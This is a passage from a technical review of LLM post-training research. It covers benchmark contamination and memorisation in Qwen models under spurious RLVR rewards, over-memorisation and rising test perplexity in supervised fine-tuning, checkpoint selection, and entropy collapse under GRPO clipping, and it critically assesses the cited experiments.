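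AIME, an American school mathematics competition, could have supplied a better control, since the 2024 and 2025 exams have the same format and only the 2024 exam was available when Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. Yan and colleagues treat AIME-2025 as uncontaminated elsewhere. But their appendix lists "AIME" among the benchmarks on which answer perplexity drops without separating the two years, so the drop could come from 2024 alone or from both. A drop on 2024 alone would support their account, while a drop on 2025 as well would be a false positive, because the model can't have memorised those questions.

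### Completing questions from their first few words

The evidence that Qwen has memorised MATH-500 is much stronger than the evidence that falling answer perplexity reveals this memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut benchmark questions short and asked models to continue them. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question.

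The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model exactly reproduced the last 40% after seeing the first 60%. The last column gives the status Yan and colleagues assign to the benchmarks they analysed most closely.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Status in Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | Contaminated |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% | |
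| AIME-2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% | |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | Fresh |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% | Contaminated |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | Clean |

Chance can't explain the 54.6%, and contamination would produce the contrast between the two AIME years. Wu and colleagues also found that, given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen model answered 53.6% correctly, against 2.4% for Llama. This result is weaker evidence of stored answers than it looks, because a model that had memorised only the questions could also do well. In the example above, the model first rebuilt the question and then wrote out a count of the solutions.

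MinervaMath is an outlier in the table. Yan and colleagues selected it as a contaminated benchmark because its scores changed dramatically under spurious rewards, but Qwen reproduced only one of its 272 questions, and Qwen's partial overlap with the true text was about the same as Llama's. Qwen could still know the answers from differently worded sources. Even so, the choice is nearly circular, because it infers contamination from the gains that contamination is supposed to explain.

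Yan and colleagues repeated the partial-prompt test before and after spurious training, using questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. On MATH-500, the model's continuations matched the original questions much more closely after training and contained the right answer more often. LiveMathBench showed no discernible improvement. This is the best behavioural evidence that spurious training itself increased recall, because Wu and colleagues' audit covers only what the model knew before this training.

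It also seems to conflict with the claim about prompts. A model that has become better at completing a question should generally assign the question a higher probability, so its prompt perplexity should fall. Both findings can hold if the questions in this group are a minority of MATH-500, or if the model's best guesses improved but it became overconfident and gave the actual tokens lower probability when those guesses were wrong. Computing prompt perplexity for this group alone would distinguish between these explanations.

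### Restoring and scaling layers

Yan and colleagues then looked for the shortcut inside the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. They copied activations from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Copying MLP activations recovered more than copying attention activations. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, recovery was very low at every layer.

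They interpret layers 18–20 as triggering retrieval of the answer, and the layers from 21 onward as an adapter that carries it to the output. To test this, they restored the starting model's MLP weights in selected layers of the trained model. They used questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they label as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500, "leaked" questions | MinervaMath, "leaked" questions |
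|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78% | 50% |
| After spurious training | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. On both benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed on questions the model had answered correctly all along. These layers therefore account for a substantial part of the improvement.

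In the first row, the starting model correctly answers 78% of the questions in the MATH-500 subset, although these subsets by definition contain only questions it had failed. Its success on a given question must therefore vary a good deal with how it samples its answer or with the evaluation settings. The "leaked" subset probably contains many questions that the model usually gets right but that counted as "wrong before, right after" by chance.

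The evidence that layers 18–20 matter more than layers 21–22 is also weaker than it looks in the table, because the first restoration covers three layers and the second covers two. Per layer, the first loses 4 points on MATH-500 and 5.3 on MinervaMath, and the second loses 3 and 5. Restoring three layers from another part of the model would have been a useful comparison. All the percentages are even numbers, as they would be with subsets of 50 questions. If the subsets were that small, the 12-point loss on MATH-500 amounts to six questions.

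The restoration lowered the score on MinervaMath by more points than on MATH-500, although Wu and colleagues found almost no verbatim memory of MinervaMath's questions. If sensitivity to layers 18–20 measures contamination, MATH-500 should have lost more. On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the "leaked" questions stayed at about 70% whichever layers changed, as the theory predicts for clean data, but accuracy on the always-correct questions was sensitive to the changes. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. The same explanation could apply to the contaminated benchmarks, where wrong-then-right and always-right questions presumably differ in difficulty too.

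A further experiment scaled the activity of ten neurons per layer instead of restoring whole layers. At layer 18, turning the neurons down lowered accuracy on the leaked questions by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. On clean questions the effects followed no pattern. The selection rule favoured neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer, so some gain from amplifying them is unsurprising, and the experiment's value lies in the clean-data result. Across the full grid of layers and scaling factors, however, accuracy moves up and down by several points almost everywhere, and the highest value, 57.5%, occurs at a layer well before 18.

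### Two worked examples

Two of the printed solutions show how hard it is to recognise recall in a single answer. The first question gives the inequality −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, with solution a < x < b, and asks for a + b. In one sample, the Qwen model uses algebra to derive a = −1 and b = 5 and answers 4. In another, it fails to add 1 to the upper bound, takes b = 4 and answers 3. Yan and colleagues checked which token each layer favoured and found that the MLP blocks at layers 23–25 still favoured "4" in the failed sample. They interpret this as a sign of the memorised answer. But 4 also appears in the failed working as the uncorrected upper bound, so the model could have been copying it from there.

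The other question asks for the infinite sum of F(n+1)/(F(n)F(n+2)) over the Fibonacci numbers, which is 2. When the chosen neurons are amplified threefold, the model writes a short program, invents its output and lists partial sums that rise to 2.519, then concludes that they converge to 2. Increasing sums that have already passed 2 can't converge to 2, so the correct answer can't have come from the working. Recall is a much more plausible explanation, although 2 is a common answer and the model may have guessed it.

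Evidence from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, is mixed. Like the older model, it completes truncated benchmark questions, and its answer token gains probability across the layers in a similar way. But copying activations doesn't produce the recovery pattern used to identify layers 18–20 in the older model. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker contamination. They also describe the mechanism as a general property of the Qwen family, but this result doesn't support that claim well.

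### The audit of individual questions

Yan and colleagues combined these tools into an audit that flags questions using a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The audit flagged 79 of 128 suspect gains (62%), but none of the 30 AIME-2025 questions or the 100 LiveMathBench questions.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the samples are small. At the 95% confidence level, no alarms in 30 questions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, and none in 100 with up to about 3%. The groups also differ, because the 128 questions are only those on which the model improved, whereas the 30 and 100 are entire clean benchmarks, most of whose questions presumably didn't go from wrong to right. A probe that had only learned to recognise improvement would also flag few of them. The fair comparison is with clean questions on which the model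 improved, but there may be too few of those to support a firm conclusion.

The 62% is also not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 128 gains came from memory. The other 49 may be misses, or the model may have got them right by chance or by learning the expected format.

### Competing explanations for the gains

Memorisation is only one possible explanation for why spurious rewards help, and some of the others do not require the model to have stored the answers.

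One possible explanation is clipping. GRPO, the RLVR algorithm used in most of these experiments, compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops encouraging an increase once the ratio exceeds a cap, often 1.2. At that cap, a token at 80% can rise to 96% in one update, while a token at 5% can rise only to 6%. Random rewards push tokens up and down regardless of whether they help, but the cap limits rare tokens more than common ones, so the model might drift towards whatever it already did most often. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and does better when it writes code. Under spurious rewards, the share of its solutions that contain code rose from 65% to over 90%.

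In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too weak to act as a learning signal. They argue that clipping mainly lowers entropy, which doesn't improve accuracy by itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also notes that some runs without clipping have performed well, so clipping can't be necessary for every gain. These objections concern the cause of the drift and don't settle whether code reasoning helps the model once it becomes more common.

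A more mundane explanation is that the starting score understated the model's ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models lose a great deal of accuracy on MATH-500 when the question is wrapped in the official chat template, which the models had not seen in pretraining. When training uses the template, most of the apparent gain only restores the accuracy the model had without it. Wu and colleagues call this memory recall, but learning to handle the template would be enough to explain it.

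*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* supports this reading. Accuracy on MATH-500 after training on entirely wrong labels was 9 points lower than after training on clean labels, and no higher than after training that rewarded only format. Given several attempts at each problem, models trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the model they started from. If training on wrong labels had led a model to recall memorized answers, it should have done better than one that had learned only to put its answer in a box, at least on a contaminated benchmark.

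"Incorrect" rewards may also be partly correct. Gupta and Joshi report that in the wrong-label study, 16.4% of the labels meant to be wrong were actually right, because the reference answers were incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. Some genuine signal can therefore leak into training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also points out that a reward for wrong answers depends on the answer key, whereas a random reward doesn't. The perplexity curves diverged in a run with incorrect rewards, so random rewards might not produce the same divergence.

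### Tests on clean data and in other model families

Wu and colleagues tried to distinguish contamination from general mathematical strength by generating new arithmetic problems, with random numbers and operations, that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond what the starting model could reach in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, given only for wrong answers, quickly damaged the model, as the values of J at the start of this section predict.

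The result fits contamination well, but the experiment changed the training problems along with the test, and training prompts can decide the outcome even when the test stays the same. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math improves if it trains on mathematics. If it trains on WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot conversations, it improves little on MATH and gets worse on AMC. Long arithmetic expressions also leave less room for format or reasoning habits to help. A cleaner comparison would train on the same mathematics problems throughout and test on old and new questions of equal difficulty.

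Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training. The wording overlapped more on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic problems, and the KL divergence per token was lower. They take this as a sign that the model was retrieving the same memories both times. But Yan and colleagues describe a switch from reasoning to retrieval, which should change the responses noticeably. Small changes fit better with a model that was already recalling or solving many of these problems and became somewhat more reliable at it.

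Results from other model families challenge the contamination account most directly. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as in Qwen-Math, and concluded that contamination alone can't explain the effect. They propose instead that the outcome depends on how badly the random rewards misalign with the true ones. However, their tests relied mainly on MATH-500 and included distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs and could pick up benchmark material that way. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, saw little benefit or outright harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers also disagree about whether the gains are real. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and co-authors that attributes them to algorithmic heuristics and quirks of evaluation.

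Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, and note that the gains largely vanish on AIME 2025. The most likely answer is a mixture. MATH-500 is almost certainly contaminated, which probably explains some of the improvement there, and adaptation to the expected format probably explains much of the rest. Yan and colleagues concede a version of this for LiveMathBench, where accuracy improved slightly and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They suggest the model had learned to structure its solutions properly. The same thing must have happened on MATH-500, where those gains would count as memorization under their rule for labelling leaked questions.

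### Experiments that could validate the signal

In the main comparisons, answer perplexity fell only where accuracy rose a lot. This happened with Qwen on MATH-500, which was also contaminated, while the comparisons involving Llama, OLMo and LiveMathBench had no contamination and little or no improvement. These cases alone cannot show whether falling answer perplexity is a sign of memorisation or of any large improvement.

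A run with correct rewards would separate the two readings if it included clean questions. Correct rewards on MATH-500 wouldn't be enough, because recalled answers earn them too and the shortcut could still form. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems would be a better test, because correct rewards produced real improvement on them and answers such as 6490.42220471333 are impossible to guess. If the perplexity of those answers straight after the question also fell during training, the signal would respond to ordinary learning. If it stayed high while accuracy rose, that would considerably strengthen the memorisation reading. The Llama and QwQ models that improved under random rewards offer a similar test.

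Researchers also need to assign contamination at random. So far, they have compared old questions with new ones, or one company's model with another's, and these differ in many ways besides exposure. A researcher could write several hundred new problems and add a random half, with their answers, to a model's pretraining data, some once and some many times. After RLVR, any systematic difference in answer perplexity between the two halves would have to come from the exposure. Repeating the training with correct, incorrect and random rewards would show whether spurious rewards make the model rely on memory more than correct ones do.

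Yan and colleagues don't specify how far answer perplexity has to fall, or text perplexity to rise, before a developer should suspect a shortcut. With planted questions, a researcher could choose a threshold on one set of runs and count the misses and false alarms on another. The audit's figures can't be used as these error rates because they come from a probe of the model's activations rather than perplexity. The probe also requires access to the weights and labelled examples to train on.

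## Supervised fine-tuning with rising test perplexity and steady accuracy

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described and named over-memorisation. Yan and colleagues linked their rising full-text perplexity to this pattern.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a dataset built by rewriting problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). During training, they used the GSM8K test set to measure how often the model's final answer was right and the perplexity of the reference solution, including both the steps and the answer, given the question.

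Test perplexity here excludes the question's tokens, so it measures only the completion's likelihood and doesn't show whether prompts became less probable. It also differs from the answer perplexity that fell under spurious rewards, which covers only the final answer. Test perplexity could rise and answer perplexity fall in the same model if the final answer became more probable straight after the question while the reference steps became less probable.

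### When the perplexity rises

Test perplexity starts rising sooner at higher learning rates. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, test perplexity fell and then rose within ten epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴. At 2×10⁻⁵, it stayed fairly low for ten epochs but reached 16 in a 20-epoch run, with accuracy still above 70%.

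In full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, perplexity began to rise around epoch 3, earlier than with the LoRA-based methods. Extending LoRA to more of the network also raised perplexity. Ruan and colleagues saw the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and with training sets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples.

They also tested GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

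| Epoch | GPQA perplexity | GPQA accuracy | HumanEval perplexity | HumanEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 5.4% | 1.66 | 37.8% |
| 2 | 4.51 | 21.6% | 1.82 | 47.0% |
| 4 | 7.47 | 22.3% | 2.13 | 48.2% |
| 6 | 14.77 | 25.0% | 2.58 | 50.6% |
| 8 | 30.08 | 23.0% | 3.26 | 48.2% |
| 10 | 40.53 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 50.6% |

The GPQA result is weak evidence, even though it looks dramatic. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model never scored higher than that. Its starting score of 5.4% probably means that it rarely gave an answer in the expected form. Training may have taught it to pick an option without teaching it any science, in which case it had no scientific ability to lose as perplexity rose.

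HumanEval is a better example because a model can't pass programming tests by guessing. The model solved 21 more problems after ten epochs than before training, even though the reference programs had become less probable at every measurement. The pattern also appeared in open-ended chat, where perplexity rose from 2.90 after one epoch to 21.88 after ten, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 5.9% to 10.8%.

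### A normal and an over-memorised checkpoint

To test whether the rise in perplexity is harmful, Ruan and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one LoRA run, a "normal" one from epoch 3 and an "over-memorised" one from epoch 10. The epoch 10 checkpoint has about 4.5 times the test perplexity, which means its loss is 1.5 nats higher per token.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
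| MATH accuracy | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Average accuracy on six out-of-distribution benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy with an added opening sentence (average of four) | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Lexical diversity of samples | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Semantic diversity of samples | 9.1 | 6.6 |

The accuracy gaps are small, and about half of the out-of-distribution gap comes from one benchmark, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where the checkpoints scored 17.9% and 12.0%. MMLU questions have four options too, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, and the difference may only reflect how often each checkpoint gave a readable answer. Without that benchmark, the average gap shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.2. The over-memorised checkpoint did better on Minerva, one of the other five benchmarks.

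Gaps of this size are common between checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 runs, mostly on MetaMathQA subsets, and found a median difference of 3.5 points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. When they chose the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so most of its apparent advantage was luck. Ruan and colleagues compared a single pair of checkpoints without error bars, so their accuracy gaps could easily be luck as well.

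The added sentences were neutral openings such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." With each of the four, the over-memorised checkpoint scored 1.1 to 2.0 points below the earlier one, but these aren't four independent tests, since they used the same questions and checkpoints. A simpler explanation than memorised solutions is that the later checkpoint had longer to adapt to the one prompt template used for every training example. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that much of the apparent brittleness of SFT comes from such fixed templates and disappears when the training prompts vary.

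The loss of diversity is much more convincing, because it was large and appeared in Llama, Mistral and Gemma with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. When Ruan and colleagues sampled three or more solutions per question, the normal checkpoint was more likely than the over-memorised one to produce at least one correct solution. It also did better when a separate model picked the best sample, and raising the over-memorised checkpoint's sampling temperature, even to 2.0, didn't close that gap. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) had already described the likely cause, which is that fine-tuning makes a model so confident that extra attempts mostly repeat the same wrong answer.

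Expected calibration error rose from 0.145 to 0.204, which also suggests growing overconfidence but is harder to interpret. The metric groups responses by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Ruan and colleagues defined confidence as the average token probability over the whole response. Most tokens in a long solution are easy to predict, so this average can be above 0.9 even if the model assigns a low probability to its final answer. The metric therefore doesn't measure how well the model's confidence in its final answers matches their accuracy.

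### Why one solution's likelihood says little about shortcuts

If a model samples from its own distribution, its chance of answering a question correctly is a sum over the set C(x) of all completions that end in the right answer:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} p(y \mid x)$$

Reference-solution perplexity depends on only one term of this sum over correct solutions, and that term is tiny. A 100-token solution with a perplexity of 2 has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If its perplexity rises to 9, the term shrinks further, but the sum need not change, because the lost probability can move to other correct solutions.

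The rise can also come from a minority of tokens. Suppose that a 100-token solution has 20 places where a writer could reasonably continue differently, and the reference token's probability at each falls from 10% to 0.0055%. The loss rises by 7.5 nats at each of those places and by 1.5 nats on average, so perplexity rises 4.5-fold even if the other 80 tokens are as probable as before. Similarly, Ruan and colleagues found that the same tokens had high perplexity in the normal and over-memorised models, but the values were far higher in the over-memorised model.

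They attribute this to the training loss. At each position, the gradient raises the score of the token in the training text and lowers the scores of all other tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss works the same way in a single pass over fresh data. In that setting, an alternative wording is sometimes the target and regains its probability. Repeating the data removes that correction because each training question appears with the same solution every time.

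The extra epochs increased memorisation of the training set. An attack that uses the model's loss to tell training examples from unseen ones rose in score from 58.5 to 72.2, where 50 is chance. But memorising training solutions doesn't mean the model used a shortcut on new questions. It still answered about three quarters of the GSM8K test questions correctly, even though it couldn't have recalled their solutions from the fine-tuning data, which didn't include those questions. A shortcut remains possible if pretraining included the test set, but reference-solution perplexity can't reveal that.

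### Challenges from longer reasoning traces

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence against treating rising perplexity as a bad sign. They trained models on long worked reasoning with a fixed number of updates, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Accuracy improved with more epochs, even though loss on held-out solutions rose substantially and entropy fell.

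Some of this improvement came from models finishing more responses within the length limit, which has little to do with reasoning. They finished 24% of responses after one epoch and 89% after 32, and an unfinished response can't be correct. Memorizing answers doesn't seem to explain the rest, because training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Too much repetition can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

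The share of problems that Olmo solved at least once in several attempts also rose, from 40% to 74%. This is compatible with the loss of diversity that Ruan and colleagues found, because their two checkpoints were about equally accurate on single attempts. A model that becomes twice as accurate can solve more problems in several attempts even if its samples become more alike.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also found that repeating examples helps when fine-tuning on long reasoning traces. Qwen3-14B scored 59.9% on GPQA's hardest subset after eight epochs on 2,500 examples and 46.8% after one epoch on 20,000, with 640 training steps in each case. Scores outside mathematics often dipped early in training and then recovered, so a developer who stopped at the dip would have underestimated the model. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers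 doubled the usual learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs.

### What held-out likelihood does predict

Held-out likelihood seems more useful for predicting what a model can do with many attempts or further training. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) studied fine-tuning for varied solutions to coding problems and found that the epoch with the lowest held-out loss was among the best when the model had a hundred attempts at each problem.

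Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned models with different numbers of examples and epochs and then trained each with RLVR. After SFT, held-out loss predicted the ranking of the final results better than accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.94 versus 0.75 for a Llama model and 0.90 versus 0.78 for a Mistral model. This makes sense if RLVR needs varied attempts to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) likewise found no significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after reinforcement learning.

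Kang and colleagues' predictor works only among models fine-tuned on the same dataset. When the datasets differ, the loss also depends on how closely each dataset resembles the validation text.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who wants the most accurate model on the task shouldn't choose a checkpoint by perplexity alone. In Ruan and colleagues' LoRA run, validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2 and validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The later checkpoint scored 1.3 points higher on GSM8K and MATH but 2.7 points lower on the out-of-distribution benchmarks. This expected trade-off did not appear with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA. There, the checkpoint chosen by accuracy scored 3 points higher on GSM8K and MATH than the one chosen by perplexity, and no worse on the out-of-distribution benchmarks.

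Validation accuracy may also have favoured late checkpoints because some validation questions were probably close copies of training questions. The validation set came from the unused part of MetaMathQA, which contains many rewordings of the same original problems. Chang and colleagues avoided this overlap by keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split. In their runs, choosing a checkpoint by likelihood scored 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one. Choosing by accuracy avoided that loss but was not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint.

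Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss can hurt performance more for agents, which are models that work through a task over several turns. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained a model to answer questions using a search tool. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest success rate always came from epoch 3 or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

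Loss is a more reliable guide to output quality when the runs being compared are the same length. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied learning rate and batch size in one-epoch runs on four commercial datasets. For a given model, dataset and tuning method, runs with lower validation loss generally produced better output. When they varied the number of epochs instead, loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40–120% on the harder tasks, while the quality score held steady or improved. General instruction-following often deteriorated over the same epochs, which was not visible in the task score.

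A tuning method can reach a lower loss than another and still perform worse on the task. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), LoRA reached a lower held-out loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) but scored much worse on carrying out multi-step procedures (2.54 against 4.11).

Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the most accurate checkpoint within a range of validation perplexity that they don't specify. The advice on epochs seems reasonable for short solutions like those in MetaMathQA, but the results on long reasoning traces are evidence against applying it to them.

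### Merging checkpoints and reweighting tokens

Ruan and colleagues propose two remedies. Checkpoint merging adds half of each checkpoint's change to the original weights, which amounts to averaging the two checkpoints:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\theta_3 - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{10} - \theta_{\text{base}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_3 + \theta_{10})$$

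The merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and averaged 61.4% on the out-of-distribution benchmarks, beating both checkpoints on each measure. It still beats them out of distribution when the MMLU questions are left out. Averaging two early checkpoints would be a useful comparison, since weight averaging might help even when neither model has over-memorised.

Memorisation-aware reweighting changes the training loss instead. It multiplies each token's loss by one minus the probability the model gives that token, so a token given 99% probability has a weight of 0.01 and one given 10% has a weight of 0.9. After ten epochs, test perplexity was less than half that of ordinary SFT. The out-of-distribution average was 60.9%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary SFT, but more than half of that gain came from MMLU. GSM8K accuracy was 76.4% with either loss, so halving the perplexity of the reference solutions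 did not change how many questions the model answered correctly.

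## Entropy collapse in completions and prompts

Repeating the same solutions in SFT makes a model overconfident. RLVR also makes models overconfident, often early in training, even though it has no fixed solutions to repeat. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models on mathematics and coding problems. On average, 73% of the fall in completion entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

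When nothing in the loss held entropy up, a simple curve related accuracy R to entropy H:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Since e^H is roughly the model's perplexity on its own samples, accuracy rises linearly as that perplexity falls towards 1, reaching a maximum of b − a when entropy is zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, curves fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy about 200 steps later with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward. But two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit a simple formula, whether or not one causes the other. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting value during training, accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 10% to 34%, compared with 31% in the run where entropy collapsed.

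### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

At each position the model gives every token v a score z_v, called a logit, and a probability p_v proportional to exp(z_v). Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz_v. A token's probability then rises if its logit went up by more than the average (weighted by probability), and falls otherwise. Substituting these changes into the definition of entropy gives

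$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim p}\big(\log p_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens that were already likely get the larger logit increases. For example, if token A has a probability of 80% and token B has 20%, entropy is 0.500 nats. Raising A's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy to 0.478, while raising B's by the same amount instead increases it to 0.522.

In a simplified version of the reinforcement learning update, each token's logit changes in proportion to its advantage A(v), so that

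$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim p}\big(\log p_v,\ A(v)\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls if likely tokens tend to receive above-average rewards. In a reasonably capable model they usually do, because the answers it favours are right more often than the ones it rarely gives. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training in Qwen2.5-7B and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness. A few tokens had far more influence than the rest. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

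The formula also implies that penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy, which is the squeezing effect already described for preference training.

The formula's accuracy depends on whether it uses measured logit changes or advantages. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, measured the logit changes between successive checkpoints and used them to compute the covariance. This predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 13% in its size. Because the logit changes were given, the result mainly confirms the algebra. Jin and colleagues used advantages instead, as a developer would have to do to forecast entropy from rewards, and found only small rank correlations with the step-to-step change in entropy. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent and their runs used AdamW. The covariance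 therefore explains why entropy usually falls over a whole run, but it isn't a reliable forecast of the change at the next step.

### Positive advantages and clipping

In GRPO, every token of a completion gets the same advantage. Most sampled tokens were already likely under the model, so a positive advantage usually makes likely tokens even likelier, and a negative advantage usually lowers their probability. Jin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy was 0.366 before training. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and rose to 0.884 when they used only tokens with zero or negative ones. Ordinary training on all tokens gave 0.018, so the positive advantages had the larger effect.

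Clipping changes this balance when GRPO uses one batch of samples for several updates. GRPO caps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. This cap holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so it blocks rises that would have increased entropy. GRPO also sets a lower limit on the ratio, 0.8 by default, below which it stops discouraging a token with a negative advantage, and this protects unlikely tokens from falling further.

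*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives both effects for simplified updates. The result depends on pretrained models concentrating most of their probability on a few tokens, and it need not hold for other distributions. "Clip-higher", a popular remedy for entropy collapse, is easily confused with clip-high, but it raises the upper limit, so clipping is less frequent and entropy increases.

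Jin and colleagues varied the limits in runs with four updates per batch. The table gives average accuracy over 64 samples per question and the share of questions solved at least once in those samples, both averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping | Lower and upper limits | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80, 1.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
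| Higher upper limit | 0.80, 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower lower limit | 0.72, 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Higher lower limit | 0.88, 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | None | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Both limits affected entropy in the predicted direction. Raising the upper limit from 1.20 to 1.28 made final entropy 30 times higher but changed average accuracy by only one point.

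Clipping can't be the whole cause of entropy collapse. With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1, so clipping never applies, but entropy still fell to 0.118. The rewards alone must have caused that fall.

### Why entropy falls under random rewards

Random rewards isolate the effect of clipping. If rewards are coin flips, the advantage is independent of how likely a token was and averages zero. The covariance is then zero as well:

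$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p_v, A(v)\big) = \mathbb{E}[\log p_v\,A(v)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p_v]\,\mathbb{E}[A(v)] = 0$$

So the approximation predicts no change in entropy on average. But when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

They give two reasons for the mismatch. The approximation keeps only effects proportional to the step size η, and it leaves out clipping. Without clipping, the largest remaining effect is proportional to η²:

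$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\,c\,\Phi(p)\,\eta^2$$

Here c is a positive constant that depends on how many completions the model samples per prompt, and Φ depends on how lopsided its distribution is. With only two possible tokens, at probabilities β and 1 − β,

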